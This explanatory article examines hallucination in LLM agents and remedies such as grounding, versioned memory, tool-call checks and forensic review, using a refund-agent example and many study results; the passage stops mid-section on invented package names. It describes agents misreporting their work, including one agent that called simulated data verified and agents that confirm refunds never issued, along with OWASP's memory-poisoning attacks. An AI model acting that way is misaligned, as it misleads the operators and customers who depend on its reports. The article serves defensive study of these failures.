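# Grounding, versioned memory and forensic review as remedies for hallucination errors in AI agents

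## What goes wrong when an AI agent acts on something it made up?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, calling tools such as databases or payment systems and often keeping a memory. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible content that is false or has no support in their sources. An agent can act on this invented content and, if it saves the content to memory, base later actions on it too. Security guidance recommends three remedies. Grounding makes the agent's statements and actions depend on data from a designated trusted source. Versioned memory keeps earlier states of what the agent has stored, so that an operator can undo a false entry. Forensic review examines the agent's recorded decisions after a failure to find the one that caused it.

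### The loop and the memory

An agent runs in a loop. The model writes a thought about what to do next and then issues an action, usually a tool call. The software around the model adds the tool's result to the model's input, and the model writes its next thought. The recorded sequence of thoughts, actions and tool results in one task is the agent's trajectory. Short-term memory lasts only for the current session. Long-term memory is stored outside the model and kept between sessions. It holds facts, summaries and past experiences, and a memory entry may return to the model's input weeks after the agent wrote it.

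*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making by an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. The agent instead has a belief about that state. It forms a plan from the belief and its goal, then chooses an action based on the belief and the plan. The action changes the surroundings, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state, the action and the belief. The agent then writes the action and the observation to memory and revises its belief. A false belief can therefore distort the plan, the tool call and even how the agent reads the result. The loop has no separate step that compares the belief with the true state, so any correction has to come through what the agent observes or the feedback it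 receives.

### A refund agent and a 90-day window

Suppose a shop's written policy allows returns within 30 days, and an agent handles refund requests. A customer wants to return a kettle she bought 60 days ago. The agent looks up the purchase date but does not open the policy document. It then writes in its reasoning that the return window is 90 days, a plausible figure in retail, and calls the refund tool. The call succeeds. At the end of the session, the agent saves a summary to long-term memory that includes the 90-day return window.

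A week later another customer asks about a purchase made 75 days ago. The agent retrieves the saved line and approves the refund. The model invents nothing in this second session. Its answer comes from its own memory, so a checker that only compared the answer with the model's input would pass it.

If a chatbot without tools had told the first customer that she had 90 days, the statement would have been just as false. But a person would have had to rely on it before any refund was issued, and a member of staff processing the return might have checked the policy. The agent issued the refund based on its own false statement, with no person in between. Lin and colleagues likewise distinguish agent hallucinations from "linguistic errors". Agent hallucinations take more forms than a wrong answer does, pass through more steps before anyone sees them, and can have physical or financial consequences.

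### Where in the loop the invention happens

The survey sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise. Reasoning hallucinations are plans that look plausible but are logically flawed or unsupported. The 90-day figure is one of these, and it fits well with a cause the survey lists, that an agent tends to be overconfident when it plans beyond the limits of its knowledge. Execution hallucinations arise when the agent turns the plan into a tool call. It may pick a tool that does not exist or make up a parameter, such as an order number that no customer supplied, and then report the step as done. Perception hallucinations are observations that don't match the actual surroundings, as when an agent misreads the date on a photographed receipt.

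The survey puts memory errors in their own group, called memorization hallucinations, in which an agent treats what it has stored as reliable without validating it. It divides these errors into bad updates and bad retrievals. For example, a poor ranking method can return an entry that only resembles what the agent needs, such as the return policy for a different class of goods, and an out-of-date index can return last year's policy. When several agents work together, communication hallucinations can also occur, in which one agent passes on a false statement as if it were reliable and the others build on it. The survey names eighteen causes across the five groups.

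The survey defines hallucination broadly, including misunderstood goals and faulty sensors, which few people would call invention, and it does not count how often each type occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failures of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that reached the final result. In 25 of them (26%), that fault was a fabrication, meaning that an agent had asserted a fact or a lookup result it never observed, or had passed a placeholder to a tool as though it were real data. Another 40 (42%) began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. The share of fabrications ranged from 7% in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs web, file and coding agents, to 39% in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of role-named experts. Invention is therefore a common origin of agent failure but probably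 not the main one, and removing every invented fact would leave most of these runs open to failure for other reasons.

In the 88 runs from the same study for which Wang and colleagues could measure it, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the study includes no human agreement figures. The kind of fault was the hardest thing to label, so the 26% is best read as a rough figure.

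### How errors accumulate

The usual argument for worrying about long tasks is that the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *t* steps right with probability *pᵗ*. With a 1% error rate per step, about 63% of 100-step tasks contain at least one error, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

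Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. That length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, an agent's chance of finishing without an error drops below 50% at about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so at about 693. Because a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, they do not see the formula as grounds for pessimism. They acknowledge that it assumes a constant and independent error rate and no self-correction.

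The refund agent directly violates the independence assumption. Suppose it receives 20 requests a month for purchases between 31 and 90 days old. If it guessed the policy each time and was wrong 1% of the time, it would wrongly approve one such refund every five months on average. Once it saves the 90-day limit and applies it, it approves all 20 every month. The loss depends mainly on whether the agent stored the error and how often it reads the entry, and little on the per-step error rate.

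Independence can also fail in a subtler way, if a model errs more once its own errors are in its context. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a deliberately trivial task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models they tried, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without intermediate reasoning.

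Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Length alone could have caused this, since models tend to do worse with longer inputs. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the experimenters gave the model a made-up record of its earlier answers, with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no wrong answers, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models above 200 billion parameters almost entirely overcame the effect of length, but their own mistakes still made them less accurate.

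Unlike the other models, Qwen3 reasoning models, which are trained to think before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The experimenters suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in front of them, and these models' earlier reasoning is removed from the context between turns. Shortening the history also helped the other models. Asking models to re-check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

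Most current agents run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning in its pure form may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. But the result is only partly reassuring. The experiment scored each turn's update by itself, whether or not the total carried into it was right, and it kept the dictionary and all the earlier words in view, so a model could ignore its past answers and work out the total again from the start. The refund agent that reads "90 days" in its memory can't recheck the figure unless something makes it open the policy. Sinha and colleagues also looked at annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of those in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on reading the annotations, and they acknowledge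 that it is hard to tell whether a single step is correct in such tasks.

The no-correction assumption also fails, because agents sometimes recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later ones, including 76.0% of those of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a checksum algorithm in which every step depends on the one before, using a long chain of tool calls. The method moved intermediate work out of the model and repeated the elementary operations to check them for consistency. The study presents the result as evidence against the compounding argument. Weaker models fare worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made at least one error in 79% of its runs on one multi-turn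 tool-use benchmark and in 96% on another, with limited recovery in both.

### When the record is clean and the world is not

In the adding task, an error exists only in the text, so replacing the wrong total with the right one fixes it completely. An agent with tools also leaves effects outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agent's record, meaning everything it can read about its own past, from the state of the world that its actions produced. They took 319 frozen states from a planning benchmark, where the task is to fill a grid such as a weekly meal plan. In each state, the agent was two-thirds of the way through the task and had entered a wrong value that was still in the grid. They then edited the record, left the world unchanged, and had another model (gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5)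 continue the task.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct. The share was 51% when the agent received a note with no content, and 66% when it received an equally long, truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value. When they instead rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value all along, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was visible in both cases. Plausibly, the model uses the record to work out what remains to be done, and treats the rewritten entry as finished. They leave this open, because the note and the rewritten action also differed in position and apparent author. The 24-step limit may also have contributed, since 71% of the continuations reached it.

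A companion experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications with a database behind them. When a database write had not taken effect, task success was 28% if the agent received a false success receipt and 45% if it received a truthful failure message. When the write had taken effect, task success was 49% with a truthful success receipt and 38% with a false failure message. The experimenters created these mismatches on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how often they occur in real use. Mismatches also arose unprompted in the planning benchmark, where 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished ended with a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

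Deleting the refund agent's 90-day line does not bring back the money. If the deletion also removes every trace of the mistake, the agent loses the information it needs to flag the refunds it has already paid.

### The three remedies in one document

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends all three remedies in a single list. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, and the guide reached version 1.1 in December 2025. It calls the refund agent's problem "cascading hallucination": an agent generates inaccurate information, and its memory, tool use or exchanges with other agents then reinforce it over many decisions.

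The guide is mainly about attackers. All four of its scenarios for cascading hallucination start with someone planting a falsehood. So does a scenario similar to the refund example, in which an attacker puts incorrect refund policies into a customer-service system's shared memory and other agents then apply them. The damage spreads the same way when the agent makes up the policy itself. But defenders may be able to detect a planted entry by its unusual source or pattern of access, while the agent's own invention arrives through the normal channel.

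In the guide's Playbook 2, on memory poisoning and corrupted knowledge, OWASP calls for "probabilistic truth-checking" of new knowledge against trusted sources, and a record of where it came from, before an agent commits it to long-term storage. In case a false entry still gets in, OWASP calls for version control of knowledge updates, snapshots (saved copies of the whole memory at one moment), and rollback to an earlier validated state when an anomaly is found. It also wants operators to track the lineage of AI-generated knowledge (how each item developed and from what) so that investigators can trace a falsehood to its origin.

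The practices in Playbook 2 are reasonable engineering, but OWASP cites no measurements of their effect. The guide contains no comparison of error rates with and without truth-checking, and no test of whether rollback or lineage tracking reduced harm. OWASP also doesn't explain how a probabilistic truth-check should work or how confident the check must be before it accepts an entry. In the guide's summary of threats, OWASP acknowledges that a second validation of AI-generated knowledge has the same scaling limits as human oversight.

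### Before the error, after storage, after the harm

Grounding is the earliest safeguard because it stops the agent from relying on a made-up fact in the first place. If the refund agent has to read the policy before it states a return window, or if the refund tool checks the purchase date against the policy, the 90-day figure never becomes a premise. Checking whether a fact is true when the agent saves it applies the same idea one step later. The first bad refund may already have gone out by then, but the check can still prevent the next 20. Wang and colleagues judged that keeping the source of every stored fact would have been the most direct control in 20 of their 95 failures, mostly the fabrications.

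Once a person or monitoring system has noticed the false entry, versioned memory limits how long the agent keeps using it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) offers some evidence that memory is the right place to intervene, since it found that errors usually spread more through what a system stores than through the follow-up questions its wrong answers prompt. But Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Both of their estimates come from reading trajectories, not from rerunning the agents with the controls in place.

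Forensic review starts after the harm, usually with a complaint or an accounting discrepancy. The reviewer uses the trajectories to trace the refund on day 75 back to the memory entry, and the entry back to the earlier session in which the agent wrote "90 days" without opening the policy. This requires logs complete enough to link the two sessions, and the shop must still decide what to do about the refunds it has paid.

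## Does access to trusted data make an agent's statements more accurate?

Grounding would have made the refund agent fetch the return policy before answering and cite a passage for each statement. In tests from 2025 and 2026, access to search usually lowered a model's error rate, sometimes by more than half, but errors remained in every test. In many of them, the model cites a real source that doesn't support the claim, which a reader is less likely to notice than an invented source.

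### From the question to the answer

Suppose the customer asks whether she can return a kettle after 60 days and who pays the postage. The agent first turns her message into a search query, such as "return period kitchen appliances". Search software compares the query with a chosen collection of documents. A keyword search looks for shared words. An embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and looks for the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. The software then ranks the results and places the best few passages in the model's input.

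The model writes its answer from those passages and cites them. A checker then splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the passage it cites. The checker may be the same model, a different one, or a small classifier trained for the purpose. If a passage doesn't support its claim, the agent can search again, delete the claim, or tell the customer it couldn't find the answer and pass her to staff.

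The core of the method is retrieving and then answering, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research software, compares it to working from an open book instead of from memory. The checking step and the option to decline are additions, and a product advertised as grounded may lack both.

A mistake at an early step, such as retrieval, can carry through to the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool retrieved a real court order by another judge and built an answer around it, crediting the order to Wilgarten. The order used the word "judge" nine times and concerned a plaintiff named William Luther, which probably made its embedding resemble that of the query. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems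 Still Hallucinate?* (2026) points out that a false answer can begin in retrieval, generation or the interaction between them.

### A claim can be grounded and false

Groundedness measures how closely an answer keeps to its sources:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ claims made

Suppose an agent makes ten claims in a reply, and the passages it retrieved support eight of them. The reply's groundedness is 80%. One of the supported claims, that the shop refunds return postage, comes from last year's policy. The shop dropped the refund in January, so the claim is grounded but false. The other seven supported claims are true, and the two unsupported claims may be true or false, so between seven and nine of the ten claims are true. If the agent deletes the two unsupported claims, groundedness rises to 100%, but one of the eight remaining claims is still false.

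A claim can also be true without support. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested agents that explore databases and report what they find. It counted correct insights that the agent could not have inferred from its inputs but may have remembered from training. Most models produced none, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 4%. Such a claim does no harm by itself, but the agent's operator can't tell it apart from a lucky guess. The count excludes false insights, so it is not an overall error rate.

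Published groundedness scores use different standards of support. In computer science, a grounded answer is usually one that agrees with the documents the model received. Magesh and colleagues also require the cited source to be the law that governs the question. The outdated postage claim would meet only the first standard. An agent can also raise its score by saying very little, so the score needs to appear next to the share of questions it answered.

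### The same model with and without search

A test of what retrieval contributes has to compare the same model with and without it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using web search for two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking. The benchmark contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. In each conversation, a second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions.

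The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside coding, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each response. An automatic checker built on GPT-5-mini looked for each cited source and read its full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the content. In coding, a whole response counted as a hallucination if it contained code to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

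| Hallucination rate (%) | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and reduced it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate fell most in research and medicine. It was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Opus 4.5 on coding.

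The rates are higher than the share of false claims, because a true claim with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination. A model without search also has to recall its citations from memory, so some of the improvement comes from finding real references. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. This may be partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model can then name the right paper but still have to guess at the details.

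OpenAI's tests of its own GPT-5 models show much lower hallucination rates on easier material. The LongFact benchmark tests long answers on general topics, and FActScore tests biographies. With browsing disabled, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on LongFact's questions about specific people, places and other objects, and 3.7% on FActScore. With browsing enabled, the rates were 0.8% and 1.0%. The older o3 model's rate on FActScore fell further, from 24.2% to 5.7%. Fan and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind tend to use topics that the web covers extensively, which helps explain why their own rates are so much higher.

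Ordinary use falls somewhere in between. On a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. There is no matching figure with browsing disabled, so these results show how many errors remain after search, but not how many it removed.

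Search seems to help most with short factual questions whose answers the model hasn't memorised. SimpleQA is a set of such questions, chosen to be hard. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly and 40% incorrectly, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% accuracy for the same model with web search. That leaves little room for improvement, since an estimated 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors. The two accuracy figures come from separate reports, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be explained by small differences in set-up.

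All of these comparisons use the open web, where anyone can publish. A shop's policy database is smaller and more reliable, but it may not contain the answer. The best evidence on curated collections comes from the field of law.

### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers made strong claims for grounding when they launched their first AI products. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three retrieval-based products on 202 questions and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval. The researchers publicly registered the questions beforehand so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

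The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An additional rater, who had only the written criteria, gave the same final label to 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support, and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on just over one question in six, but it declined to answer or gave no citation on more than 60% of the questions, so it hallucinated in nearly half of its remaining answers. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

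Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. A link to a real case helps only if the lawyer reads the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators ask whether the cited authority justifies the claim, since a real citation alone doesn't make the claim reliable.

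The 2024 rates are now mainly of historical interest because the study doesn't cover the companies' newer products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's owner released CoCounsel that August.

Later tests used other designs and had mixed results. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded anonymised answers to 200 questions, most of them contributed by large law firms. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products.

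ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the test compared a legal database with the open web and had no condition without retrieval. The legal database improved the citations but made almost no difference to accuracy. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the market leaders did not appear, so it is unknown how their newer products would have done.

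*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested products from both leaders, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on a harder task. The tools had to survey US states' unemployment insurance rules, where a single missed statute makes an entry wrong. Westlaw AI reached 58% accuracy and Lexis+ AI 64%, both below a standard RAG system. Errors in the study included missed provisions, misread exceptions and confusion between related legal concepts. Vals AI saw the same weakness on a small scale, with scores averaging 14 points lower on its 14 questions that covered several jurisdictions.

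The errors that matter in practice are those left in the finished work after a person has used the tool. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. This is encouraging for retrieval, although students who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than a busy lawyer would.

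### When the retrieved material does not contain the answer

Retrieval sometimes returns passages that are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question. An agent should then decline to answer, but access to documents can make it less likely to decline. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases from those where the model had enough information but still answered incorrectly.

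Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an agent can apply it while working. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the contexts for about 1,450 questions from three public benchmarks. In one of them, Musique, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies 20 text snippets with each.

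Models declined to answer less often once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The models also answered more questions correctly, but when the context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined. The researchers suggest that any text on the topic may make a model more confident, even if it doesn't contain the answer. Even with sufficient context, most of the models gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

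Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the larger models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passages filled a gap in what it had learned, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) used both to predict whether the answer was a hallucination, and the system declined to answer if the predicted risk was above a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers was 2% to 10% higher than when using the model's confidence alone. The gain varied by model and benchmark. For Gemma 27B, a small open model, it exceeded 10% on HotpotQA when the system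 answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk, but there was no gain on Musique. The operator still has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one leaves more customers without an answer.

These models date from 2024, and some newer ones decline to answer far more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors, although its accuracy was two points lower.

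Whether a model declines to answer also depends on how unfamiliar the subject is. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones, possibly because they had seen traces of the obscure ones in training. If a shop's agent behaves the same way, it is more likely to make a confident error about a rarely used clause of the returns policy than about a product that doesn't exist.

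### Research agents and their citations

An agent that writes a research report goes through these steps many times, often with several models passing text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a game of telephone. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Both the content and the citations can change at each handover.

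Hirsch and colleagues examined three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks, sampling up to 200 sentences from each component. They compared each sentence only with the input that component had received, so errors from earlier components weren't counted against it. They first checked whether the input supported the sentence. If it did, they checked whether the input had citations and whether the component had kept enough of them.

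Components that handled one document at a time had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the error rate was 62.0% for the searcher's summaries of all the documents returned by a query and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. These figures include missing and incomplete citations, so the share of invented content is lower. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% originated in the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

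The researchers then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original sources instead of the researcher agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their cited sources rose by 5%, with no loss in the quality of the reports. The gain is small for such direct instructions, which suggests that most of the problem lies in how models combine several sources.

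Citation quality across whole reports varies widely with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two benchmarks. In DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, which draws 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the gap between 94% and 65% does not show a decline.

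### How far automatic checkers can be trusted

Language models checked the claims in most of these studies because reading sources takes people too long. In Fan and colleagues' study, two annotators needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims. The automatic checker agreed with the annotators' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. An older checker, SAFE, reached 81.8% on content. It uses only the snippets returned by a search engine, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence appears deeper in the document.

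Checkers agree with humans less often when they must classify the type of error. The method used by Hirsch and colleagues, which chose from six labels, matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Small checkers can be good enough for the simpler task of judging whether a passage supports a claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes two of them, MiniCheck and HHEM, as matching large models at a fraction of the cost, which would make it affordable to check every claim an agent makes.

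A checker can pass an unsupported claim or flag a supported one. These errors have different consequences, but agreement figures combine them. Results in *Sufficient Context* allow them to be separated for a related task, deciding whether a context contains an answer. On 115 human-labelled examples, the published rates imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient contexts and accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient ones. FLAMe, a cheaper model, also rejected 4 but accepted 10. TRUE-NLI accepted only 3 insufficient contexts but rejected 17 sufficient ones.

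False alarms matter more as agents improve. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 20 of every 100 claims are unsupported, it flags 18 of them along with 8 supported claims. If only 2 in 100 are unsupported, it flags about 2 unsupported claims and 10 supported ones. An agent that deletes every flagged claim would then remove five supported claims for each unsupported one. It would be better for the agent to search again when the checker flags a claim, and to delete the claim only if the second search finds no support.

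### When the trusted data is wrong

The accuracy of a grounded statement depends on its source, and even a trusted source can be out of date. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited as support the case that had overturned it. The tool also stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned. It cited a real case that was still valid but described the older, overruled decision, so a filter that removed overruled cases would have let the citation through.

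Filtering can even make an error harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation, which left the reader with a false claim and no easy way to check it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because the case carried a warning flag.

Grounding does not protect against a source that is wrong, whether through a simple mistake or deliberate tampering. Under the definition used by Joren and colleagues, a context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. If an attacker changes the return period in the shop's policy document to 90 days, as in OWASP's scenario of planted refund policies, an agent that quotes the document faithfully will score 100% for groundedness. To prevent this, the shop has to name one system of record for each fact, control who can edit it, and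 withdraw old versions from the search index, none of which a groundedness score measures.

Grounding lets ordinary software confirm with certainty that a cited document exists in the collection and that a quoted passage appears in it word for word. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgement, and the best checker in Fan and colleagues' comparison still disagreed with people about one time in eight. The passage itself may also be false if the shop's records are wrong. If the agent stores its citations, a shop that discovers its postage rule was out of date can correct the document and list every customer whose answer relied on the old rule.

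## Can trusted data keep an agent's actions from resting on invented facts?

Checking an action is often easier than checking a citation. Before an agent issues a refund, for example, ordinary software can look up in a database whether the order exists, who placed it and whether the shop has already refunded it. A check between the model and its tools can therefore reliably stop some actions based on invented facts, whatever the model's reasoning. The best measurements are for invented software package names, where one such check reduced the rate in installation commands to zero. There is much less evidence about the more serious mistake of acting on a real but wrong target.

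### One refund, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a customer bought a £40 kettle 20 days ago, within the shop's 30-day refund period, and wants her money back. Her order number is 48213. The agent's refund tool takes an order number and an amount.

The agent may call a tool that the shop doesn't have, such as "reverse_payment". Software can catch this with a schema, which formally describes the tools, the arguments each one needs and the format of each argument. The software checks every call against the schema before running it, and rejects calls with an unknown tool, a missing amount or a letter in the order number.

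An invented argument can satisfy the schema. An agent that never looked up the order might write 99999, which has the five digits the schema requires. The software therefore has to search the order table for that number and refuse the call if it isn't there.

The agent may also swap two digits and write 48231, which is another customer's order for a £40 toaster. The schema accepts the number because it is well formed, and the lookup accepts it because the order exists. To catch this error, the software must read the order in the system of record before it pays, and check that the account on the order matches the logged-in customer's account. It must get the customer's account number from the login, because an agent that supplies both numbers can supply a matching pair that belongs to the wrong person. The software can also check the order's purchase date against the written policy, which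 would have stopped the earlier refund on the 60-day-old kettle.

Finally, the agent may tell the customer that her refund is on its way when the refund call failed or the agent never made one. The software can read the shop's refund ledger after the call and let the agent confirm the refund only if the ledger has a matching entry. A success message from the tool is weaker evidence because it can be wrong. When Pakhomov and colleagues gave agents false success receipts, the agents completed fewer tasks than after truthful failure messages. Reading the ledger also helps when a call times out, since an agent that retries without checking may pay twice.

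| What the agent does | Schema | Existence lookup | Reading the order before paying | Reading the ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool the shop doesn't have | Rejects | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Refunds order 99999, which doesn't exist | Accepts | Rejects | Not reached | Not reached |
| Refunds order 48231, another customer's | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Not reached |
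| Reports a refund without calling the tool | No call to check | No call to check | No call to check | Finds no entry |

Some errors pass all of these checks. If the customer has bought two kettles and the agent refunds the one she meant to keep, the refund still matches the trusted data. No database records which kettle she wanted to return, so the agent has to ask her.

### Invented package names

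Researchers have studied invented names most closely in programming. A package is ready-made code that a developer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half the prompts came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

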